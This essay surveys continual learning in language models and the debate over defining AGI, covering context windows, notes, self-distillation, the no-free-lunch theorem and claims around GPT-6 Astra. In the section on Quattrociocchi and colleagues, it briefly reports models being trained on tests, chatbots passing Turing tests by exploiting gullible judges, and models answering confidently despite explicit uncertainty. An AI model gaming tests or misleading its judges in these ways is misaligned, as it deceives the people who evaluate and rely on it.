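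People forget too, but usually more gradually. One explanation is that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units so that a network can go on learning. The method's best-known tests, however, addressed a related but different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn.

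Sutskever illustrates transfer by comparing two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and the other does nearly as well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student, only more so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, by contrast, expects models to generalize better as reinforcement learning covers more kinds of task, because something similar happened in pretraining. Early models trained on a narrow range of text generalized poorly, and this changed when developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet.

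It is hard to tell from a model's successes who is right because, as Sutton points out, no outsider knows everything that went into its training. The same problem arises with the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Current systems choose little of what they learn in the long run, because developers pick the training tasks. The computer scientist Bing Liu told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out which problem it was trying to solve. It would also need some sense of how well it was doing. Sutskever's example is a learner driver, who can feel that a turn went badly without being told by an instructor.

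Choosing well what to explore could also reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that in theory this could explain the whole gap between children and models. He doubts that it does, because what children choose to explore doesn't look especially informative.

### Keeping everything in context

The simplest way for a system to retain experience is to leave it in the model's input. For each token it reads, a transformer computes a set of numbers and stores them in the key-value cache for use in processing later tokens. Nothing is lost as long as the cache is kept, and in-context learning works on everything in it.

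The amount of context needed depends on how one records the experience. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a person reads and thinks the equivalent of about 100,000 tokens in a working day. Six months of work, or 125 days, would come to 12.5 million tokens. A screen recording is much larger. At two screenshots a second and 250 tokens each, it would fill a one-million-token window in about half an hour, and six months of eight-hour days would take 1.8 billion tokens.

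Memory is the main cost. In an essay of 26 June 2026, Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, calculated how much Llama 3 70B stores for each token it reads in context, compared with each token it read in training:

- In context, the cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token. The model has 80 layers, each of which stores 2,048 numbers of two bytes each.
- In training, 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, divided by 15 trillion tokens, come to about 0.075 bits per token.

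The ratio is about 35 million to one. Patel uses it to explain why models learn so much more efficiently in context than in training. It also shows why context takes so much memory. A million tokens would need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. For a single user, six months of work would need about 4 terabytes as text or nearly 600 terabytes as screenshots.

The comparison is a valid measure of memory use, but it is misleading about learning. Anyone who has the model and the text can recompute the cache, so the cache adds no information to the text. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one takes only 17 bits. Measured by new information, the ratio is therefore at most about 230 to one.

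The training figure also depends on how much text the developers used, because it is an average per token. If they had trained the same model on 15 million tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would have had 75,000 bits of storage per token but been far worse. A low figure partly reflects how repetitive text is, since a model needs to learn the rules of grammar only once. Patel himself argues that this kind of compression helps people generalize. All users also share the same weights, which don't grow, while each user's cache gets longer with every token.

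Models also don't always use a long context well. Epoch AI notes that they can become incoherent long before the window is full, and can pay too much attention to earlier mistakes. Developers can reduce the memory a long context needs by storing less per token or consulting only part of the cache, so the Llama 3 figures are an example rather than a fixed limit.

### Notes and compaction

A system can also write down what matters and discard the rest. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post on an online forum, describes one way to do this, and developers already use simpler forms of it. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, such as "this company prefers German", which stay in its context from then on. It also saves detailed documentation to disk and can look it up later.

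The post gives an example with a context window of a million tokens. If a task needs half of the window, 500,000 tokens are left for memories. A model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each would fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer might have released a better model, which could use the old model's memories and condense them.

Writing good notes is difficult because the model has to judge what information a fresh copy of itself would lack. Developers could train this skill by having one copy write notes, giving them to another copy, and rewarding the first according to how well the second does on its tasks. Some of those tasks should be unrelated to the notes, so that the second copy learns when to ignore them.

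Compaction is a similar process within a long task. When the context is nearly full, the model replaces it with a summary and carries on. The summary can leave out something important. Patel found that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary didn't include the reason for it. A more careful summary would fix that case, but it would do less for the saxophone player, whose skill is hard to put into words.

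### Putting experience into the weights

Developers can fine-tune a model on records of its work, but simply training it to predict every word of the transcript is a poor way to teach it the job. People don't get better at a job by memorizing everything that happened each day. Reinforcement learning focuses on whatever led to success, but it needs a way to score the result and yields little information from long tasks. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that the longest chains of reasoning yield less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens.

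On-policy self-distillation tries to avoid both problems by using the same model as teacher and student. Patel's essay of June 2026 describes how it works:

1. The model works through a long session and learns from it in context. This copy, with the whole session in its input, becomes the teacher.
2. A copy without the session, the student, attempts a task of the same kind.
3. For each token the student writes, the program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher gave to every possible next token.
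4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose a client wants all invoices in German. When the student starts an invoice, it might give the German opening a probability of 5%, while the teacher gives it 90%. Training raises the student's probability, and after enough corrections it writes to this client in German without being told. Little changes where the student and teacher already agree, so the method should disturb less of what the model knew before. "On-policy" means the student practises on its own attempts, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

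The method doesn't need an automatic check of the result, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. But the student can learn only what the teacher learned in context. If the model drew the wrong conclusion from the session, distillation makes the mistake permanent. The feedback also becomes less useful after the student makes a mistake, because the teacher is then scoring text that it would not have produced itself.

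Researchers have also designed networks that update some of their weights while they run. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two from Google. Titans has a small memory network that changes its weights when the input is surprising. Hope has several blocks that update at different speeds, so the fast ones can learn new material while the slow ones preserve older material. In one test, a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Learning the second normally made the model forget much of the first, but with three levels of memory it retained nearly all of the first language. These were small models, with at most 8 billion weights, and Liu thinks the approach probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

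Separate weights for each user would also raise costs, because companies save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once. The coding tool Cursor does update a model from use, but the model learns only which suggested edits people accept, and it learns this from over 400 million requests a day, far more than any single user produces.

### The case that models don't need it

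Patel also gives the best argument against his own view, which is that even if training is inefficient, a company pays for it only once. A run that cost $1 billion would add $1 to each of a billion sessions. It would make no sense to train a person who had to read all the public code on the internet before becoming a competent programmer, but a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. Users need the model to learn well within a session, and it has been getting better at that. If six months of work fit in the context, the model would not need to change its weights.

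Amodei has defended much of this position. Transformer reports that in August 2025 he said there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". On 13 February 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, he told Patel that continual learning might not be necessary. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but a little weaker and shorter-lived, and said a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. He thought in-context learning, together with the broad knowledge models get from training, might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure. He also said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

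Amodei's main evidence was programming. Anthropic's engineers rarely complained that Claude hadn't spent a year at the company, because it could read the code and learn in minutes what takes a new employee months. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is written in the code, while a video editor has no such record of what the audience likes. Amodei replied that a capable model could study past interviews, the edit history and online comments, and could ask the staff questions. Those sources would cover much of what an editor knows, but Amodei was assuming that the model could turn them into good judgment.

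They also disagreed about long contexts. Amodei called them an engineering problem and suggested that models may get worse at long inputs because developers train them on shorter ones. Patel later took this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over well to long ones, which would make it harder to rely on the context window for six months of work. Amodei's remark is only weak evidence for that, since training on longer inputs might solve the problem.

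The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's essay of June 2025, accepted that learning on the job is useful but thought the gap between AI systems and people was one of degree. He thought people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. He said AI systems were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each experience, but were improving at both. He also thought other problems, such as models getting confused, held AI systems back on most useful tasks.

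The forecasts differ less than the arguments. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied with even odds by the end of 2028, arguing that AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research. In December 2025 Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning within a year, but thought human-level continual learning was perhaps 5 to 10 years away. Nearly everyone in this debate has a stake in it. Amodei's company sells the current kind of model, while Sutton and Sutskever have founded companies to build something different.

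### A requirement on the result or on the mechanism

Patel's test for an AI video editor is whether, after six months, it understands his preferences and his audience as well as a person would. This test concerns results, so a system that relied on notes could pass. Sutton puts more weight on the mechanism. He said that in a system that learned continually, new information "just goes into the weights", and that a system that has to carry it as context is missing something basic.

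*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues for judging by results, using the usual example that airplanes fly without flapping their wings. Humans also have no single learning mechanism to copy. Patel argues that people don't keep new experience in a separate store, but the hippocampus seems to do roughly that for recent memories.

The mechanism still matters for predicting how a system will do at work it hasn't tried. Notes are least likely to be enough for skills that people can't describe, or for lessons that only show up across thousands of small cases. This covers less than it seems to, because notes can include pictures and programs. For example, a system could save labelled images of one laboratory's macrophages and consult them before each decision.

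A system that relies on notes could count as learning on the job by the standard of results if it improved as much as a new employee over the same months, including at tasks its notes don't mention. It would fail the standard of mechanism however well it did the work. That standard can also be too easy to meet. A model that updated its weights every night would meet it even if, after six months, the model were no better at editing and Patel still preferred to hire a person.

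## The view that no intelligence is general

Patel, Sutton and Sutskever disagree about how a machine should learn on the job, but all three use people as their example of a learner that can learn to do almost any work. Goldfeder and colleagues, whose 2026 paper supplied the two axes for sorting definitions of AGI, deny that people are general at all. Goldfeder's colleagues on the paper include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta. They think AGI is a poor goal because no intelligence is general, and that developers should build systems that learn quickly and specialise.

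### Why people might not be general

People who call humans general may mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of thing, such as plan a trip, climb stairs and follow an argument. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or write music like Beethoven. This reply confuses breadth with skill level, since someone who is mediocre at a hundred different things still has broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues don't require an AGI to play chess like a grandmaster.

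Others call human intelligence general because a person can specialise in almost anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better answer to this. They argue that evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and that people adapt well only to tasks that mattered for it. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. On this view, he is good at chess only by comparison with other people, and people overlook their limits because they measure themselves against one another. LeCun's explanation for the losses is that good play requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, and human memory is too small for that.

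The chess example shows that the best human level can be far below what is possible. It doesn't show that people adapt only to what they evolved for, because, as Yudkowsky argued, they also learn things like driving and algebra. Goldfeder and colleagues list echolocation among the things people can't do at a high level, though a few blind people learn to do it crudely by clicking their tongues. A more defensible claim is that people can learn many things they didn't evolve to do, but often only to a low level.

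Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also distrust human ability as a standard. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unlike any person's, so they reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. But one can accept this and still think some minds are broader than others.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that no machine could be truly general, and for this they rely on a theorem that Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns search. There is a finite set of places to look, and each place has a value from another finite set. A problem, *f*, is one way of assigning values to all the places. An algorithm decides where to look next from the places it has already tried and the values it found there, and it never tries the same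 place twice. For any two algorithms *a* and *b*, any number of looks *m*, and any list *d* of *m* values,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b), summed over all possible problems f

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm *a* finds the values in *d*, in that order, when it takes *m* looks at problem *f*. If the algorithm involves no chance, this probability is 0 or 1, so each sum counts the problems on which the algorithm finds that list. Any score that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average over all the problems for every algorithm, including one that looks in random places.

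Three boxes are enough to show this. Boxes A, B and C stand in a row, and each holds one coin or nothing, which makes eight possible arrangements. A player may open two boxes and keep any coins inside. Two strategies both begin by opening A. In the "nearby" strategy, the player then opens B, the box next to A, if A had a coin, and C if A was empty. The "contrary" strategy reverses these choices.

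| Coins in A, B, C | Coins found by "nearby" | Coins found by "contrary" |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Neither strategy can do better than the other overall, because the contents of A give no information about the other boxes. Of the four arrangements with a coin in A, two have a coin in B and two have a coin in C.

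Now suppose coins tend to lie next to each other, so the two alternating arrangements (0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1) never occur. Over the remaining six, "nearby" finds seven coins and "contrary" finds five, so "nearby" is now the better strategy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the average no longer covers every arrangement equally.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all algorithms perform equally well on average. Any two problems that contain the same values in a different order must be equally likely. In the example, a single coin must be equally likely to be in A, B or C. With three boxes, there are 255 possible collections of arrangements that could occur. If all the arrangements in a collection are equally likely, only 15 of these collections meet the condition. With four boxes, only 31 of 65,535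 do. They also show that ordinary assumptions, such as a limit on how sharply values can change between neighbouring places, break the condition.

Real problems almost certainly break it too, as Wolpert and Macready themselves said. They added that choosing an algorithm that fits real problems requires knowing what structure those problems have, not just that they have some. If coins tended not to be near each other, "contrary" would win. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives another example. Scientists usually test several methods on held-back data and choose the one that does best. Someone who always chose the worst would do equally well, averaged over all possible problems. Nobody chooses this way, so everyone is already assuming something about the world, though Wolpert thinks this assumption is very hard to write down.

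### What the theorem means for general systems

The theorem rules out a learner that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but not one that does very well on every problem that people or machines will ever face. It also doesn't count against Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, because their formula gives simple environments more weight.

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy, writing that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a separate argument, since Wolpert and Macready count only the points an algorithm evaluates and leave out computing time. The energy argument also assumes that each task needs its own share, but a system that learns to read can use that skill for contracts, recipes and chemistry papers without learning it again for each.

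How much tasks have in common is therefore an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that they have a lot in common. In the version of the theorem for learning from labelled examples, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all possible yes-or-no labellings. Nearly all of those labellings are patternless, so no computer file could store them in much less space than the full list. But real data compress well. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets into far less space than random labels would need.

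Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether networks designed for photographs could learn from other kinds of data. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks learned to predict the labels, and the researchers could prove limits on how much worse the networks would do on new cases than on the training data. In another test, GPT-3 favoured number sequences with simple rules, and so did untrained language models with random weights. The researchers conclude that one flexible learner that prefers simple answers can work across many fields.

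Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument of this kind, writing that a preference for short descriptions is another assumption about which problems occur and is therefore consistent with the theorem. He is right, but Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that the assumption fits real data. Their evidence probably overstates the fit, because researchers tend to collect datasets in which they expect to find a pattern.

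A learner that can cover many fields won't necessarily be the best in any of them. Goldfeder and colleagues point to ecology, where a trait that helps an organism in one environment often puts it at a disadvantage in another. Neural networks can have a similar problem, called negative transfer, when training on one task makes them worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it, unless it had separate specialist parts. Many large models do have such parts and use only some of their weights for each input.

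This argument is reasonable for systems with equal resources, but general-purpose models often have far more money and data behind them than any specialised system. Nine months after the paper appeared, Claude, which also writes emails and software, helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified by computer. A specialised system might have found it at a lower cost, but broad training evidently didn't keep Claude from reaching the top of a narrow field.

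### General or universal

LeCun had made the same case more bluntly in December 2025, when he told a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly* quotes both sides. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis, posting "Demis is right".

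Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but his point was about what the brain could learn in principle. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. Hassabis thinks that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In reply to the chess example, he said that Carlsen may not play perfectly, but it is remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

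Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines, and that it would matter little if they were. Real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A rough calculation supports them. Listing a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts takes a table with about a billion entries. Most such tables have no pattern, so nobody could summarize them or work out missing entries from the rest.

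The weakness of this reply is that no machine could do so either. If "general" means handling a large share of all possible functions, then a person, GPT-6 Astra and a thermostat all fail by about the same margin, and the word can't be used to tell them apart. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. An old home computer with unlimited memory and time could meet it by trying every possible program until one fitted the data. Neither standard measures how much a system can learn with the time and memory it actually has, which is what matters in practice.

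Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Both men think that finite systems must specialise, and that people are bad at chess compared with machines but can learn an unusually wide range of things. Hassabis calls that range general, and LeCun doesn't. In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun objected to "AGI" mainly as a misnomer and proposed "advanced machine intelligence" instead. Fortune (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, both men thought large language models were well short of human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called them "nowhere near" it.

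Hassabis and LeCun do disagree about what to build. Hassabis leads the development of Gemini, a single broad model, while LeCun now works at AMI Labs on an alternative to language models. Later in 2026, according to The Decoder, LeCun suggested that language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence consists of solving new problems without prior training. This is a factual claim, and renaming AGI wouldn't settle it. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against LeCun's claim to the extent that the games were new to the models.

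### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. It wouldn't need to have mastered them all at the same time. They would measure progress by how quickly it acquires new skills. Machine Learning Times reprinted a Forbes column that welcomed this as a much-needed change from the hazy goal of AGI.

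The proposal is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues refuse to call such a system general, and they don't want to use human performance as the benchmark. They argue that a system that learns by playing against itself or exploring a simulation can surpass people without imitating them. Yet their definition requires an SAI to exceed people at every human task, so someone would still have to measure how well people perform.

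They judge other definitions by whether the goal is possible, whether the definition is consistent, and whether anyone can measure progress towards the goal. By their account, Legg and Hutter's definition sets an impossible goal, while those of Hendrycks and Chollet are inconsistent because they describe human-like ability as general. SAI is consistent because it isn't defined as general. It is also more feasible than a system that can already do everything. But "any task humans can do" includes tasks people already do perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, where a machine could be faster or cheaper but not better.

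Goldfeder and colleagues' goal is in some tension with their praise of specialists. A system that could learn to exceed people at every human task would be general in the sense that it could specialise in almost anything. They could answer that SAI might be a collection of specialists with a fast way of making new ones, much like Drexler's services. The learning process would then still be broad, even if each specialist it produced was narrow.

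Measurement is the biggest problem. Suppose system P takes 2 days to learn bookkeeping and 20 days to learn a laboratory technique, while system Q takes 10 days and 5 days. If bookkeeping counts for 80% of the score, the average learning time is 5.6 days for P and 9 days for Q. If the laboratory technique counts for 80%, the averages are 16.4 and 6 days, and Q is the faster learner. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined "utility" or said how to decide which tasks are important. They consider this question largely separate from their argument, but the answer determines which of these two systems scores better.

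Learning speed can also be measured in several ways. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games but cost far more per game, so whether it was faster depends on whether speed is measured in actions or money. Measuring speed alone also favors systems that were prepared in advance. A system already trained on bookkeeping, for example, needs no time to learn it. Chollet's formula is meant to correct for such preparation.

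Goldfeder and colleagues think SAI favours methods such as self-supervised learning and world models. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, as language models do in pretraining. World models predict the consequences of actions, which lets a system plan. Goldfeder and colleagues expect language models to struggle with long tasks because errors build up. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. This calculation assumes that the system can't notice and repair its mistakes, but GPT-6 Astra did both in the ARC-AGI-3 games when it checked its programs' predictions against what happened. A definition based on speed of learning also doesn't favour any method in advance, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that SAI doesn't dictate an architecture.

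### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Defining AGI, like defining SAI, requires a choice of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that a claim about AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the possible tasks, how often each one occurs, how to score performance, and how much computing power and other resources the system may use. A system then counts as an AGI if it meets nine conditions, which include succeeding at a set share of the tasks, adapting to a new task after limited practice, and doing better on new tasks because of its experience with earlier ones.

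Majumdar's main theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he takes a system that does one task well and another badly, and defines two distributions, each consisting entirely of one of those tasks. If the passing score lies between the system's scores on the two tasks, the system passes only under the distribution made up of the task it does well.

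The conclusion is correct but follows almost directly from the definition, since any average changes when its weights change. The proof also reveals a gap in the requirement for breadth, which sets a rate of success but doesn't require varied tasks, so a chess program that faced only chess could meet it. The proof is also incomplete, because a high score on one task doesn't guarantee that the system meets the other conditions, such as learning from earlier tasks.

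Another of Majumdar's theorems concerns small changes in the tasks. He writes that arbitrarily small changes can make a system lose its status as an AGI, but this is true only of a system that barely qualifies. His proof needs a change larger than the failure rate that the standard allows. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks to qualify, and it succeeds on 99%. If tasks that it always fails replace 3% of the total, it still succeeds on about 96%. If they replace 5%, it succeeds on about 94% and no longer qualifies.

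A third, more useful result is that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average score over all distributions equals its score on its weakest task, because a distribution can consist of that task alone. If a system must be general for every mix of tasks, it therefore has to be judged by its lowest score. GPT-5 would get zero by this standard on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. Anyone who finds that too harsh has to defend a particular mix, such as the tasks in a typical office or those an educated adult meets in a year.

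Majumdar also argues that no program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. Even if he is right, examiners could still test a particular system on a sample of tasks and estimate its success rate, as they do with people. He calls predictions of when AGI will arrive category errors, but that applies only to predictions that don't specify the tasks. Patel gives even odds that by 2032 an AI will learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does. Examiners could check whether this happens, provided someone says which jobs count.

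## The view that uneven systems are already general enough

Some researchers conclude that a machine can be general without having a person's mixture of strengths and weaknesses, and that language models already are. Most definitions of AGI exclude today's systems because of something they can't do, but there are many things people can't do either. A surgeon may be bad at reading maps, and a novelist may never have understood fractions, but we still consider both generally intelligent.

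Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that language models were already general enough despite their uneven abilities. Their main reason was that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

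This view treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as barely articulate but general. Morris and colleagues had already separated the two dimensions when they called the chatbots of 2023 "Emerging AGI". So some people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived differ only about how much ability AGI requires.

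Agüera y Arcas thinks language made the models general. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a lot about the world. It can't reliably finish a sentence about an ice cube in hot tea without some grasp of melting. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it opens up much broader abilities. People's other abilities don't depend on language in this way, since some people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from other abilities so cleanly, so the range of things one can ask them to do is open-ended. Unlike a chess program, which can't even attempt to write a recipe, a language model can attempt anything, though it may do some tasks badly.

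Two early advocates of AGI research told Musser that they disagree with this view. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. Ben Goertzel found that GPT-6 Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Goertzel's first point is an odd argument against generality, because most definitions require roughly the abilities of one capable person.

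Ethan Mollick took a more cautious position in April 2025. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, given the trouble with definitions, but thought one could credibly call them "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By this he meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, yet so unreliable in others that people often needed expertise to tell where to trust them. A system that depends on expert users in this way is not very autonomous.

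### Judging machines as we judge people

The fullest argument for this view appeared in Nature in February 2026. It was written by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. They start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They set aside the view that even people lack general intelligence as coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI.

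They argue that we know individual people have general intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, since nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand. If the same evidence counts equally for machines, they conclude, current language models have general intelligence too, because the models have provided more of it than we require of any person. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the authors' claim that "we credit individual people with general intelligence on the basis of much weaker evidence."

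Erika Johnson, writing for the authors' university, reports that they think general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design, or superhuman abilities. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few people achieve it. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later is a candidate for the third, although a mathematician worked on it with Claude.

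The comparison with people has a weak point. We overlook the surgeon's trouble with maps partly because we assume a few weeks of practice would fix it. A model that miscounts eggs in a photograph will probably keep doing so until its developer retrains it. If we credit people with general intelligence because they can fill their gaps, we shouldn't overlook similar gaps in a machine until someone shows that it can fill them too.

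Chen and colleagues reply to the objection that models learn inefficiently. They write that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good at chess as one who took a year. They are right about skill at chess, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner would be more intelligent.

### What behaviour can prove

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that behaviour alone does not establish intelligence. A large enough look-up table could list a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any typed test, yet only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. Maudlin thinks we treat the same behaviour as evidence of intelligence in people because we know they produce it in roughly the way we do. He considers this sound reasoning rather than bias against machines.

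The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. With 30 symbols, there are about 10^1477 possible texts of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin answers that the table only has to be conceivable to show that good output and intelligence are different things. He is right about the definition, but behaviour is much stronger evidence of intelligence when the system is too small to have stored its answers in advance. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be far smaller than the universe, but this assumes the disputed point that they are unintelligent.

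Other commenters questioned how Chen and colleagues handle bodies and goals. Chen and colleagues argue that motor skills are separate from intelligence, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, and call the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias". Daniel Story finds that charge puzzling, because their own definition is based on what humans can do. They could avoid the problem by excluding physical tasks from the start, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

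Chen and colleagues accept that models don't set their own goals and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner objects that an oracle may be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, because general intelligence could require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly address his objection, because nobody tells the player the goal of each game, but working out a goal that a designer has hidden is different from deciding what is worth doing.

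Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a more empirical reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They think Chen and colleagues mistake high test scores for real-world flexibility. Companies can train models on a test or on very similar material, and chatbots have passed Turing tests by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently even when the input made the uncertainty explicit.

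This finding bears on what Chen and colleagues say about hallucination, in which a model invents facts. They point out that people also have false memories and state them confidently. But a professor can usually say which parts of a subject they know poorly. If a model can't identify its own weak areas, its mistakes are harder to plan around, even if it makes fewer than the professor does.

Some of the other evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues quickly became outdated. They discounted AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because, they argued, the models had mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. The objection about obscurity does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That figure is weak evidence about intelligence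 because it depends on how fast companies adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. This makes their conclusion sound broader than their argument supports. They argue that models have the kind of intelligence ordinary people have, but many readers take "AGI" to mean a machine that could do nearly everyone's job.

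### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for reporters, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He suggested that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

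Brockman was less definite when reporters pressed him. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to an account of the briefing quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft. He described it instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

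Brockman came closest to giving a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. He said the main question was whether a system could learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considered it a detail whether the system did this by changing its weights or by writing notes. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about people's opinions, which is easier to check than a claim about intelligence.

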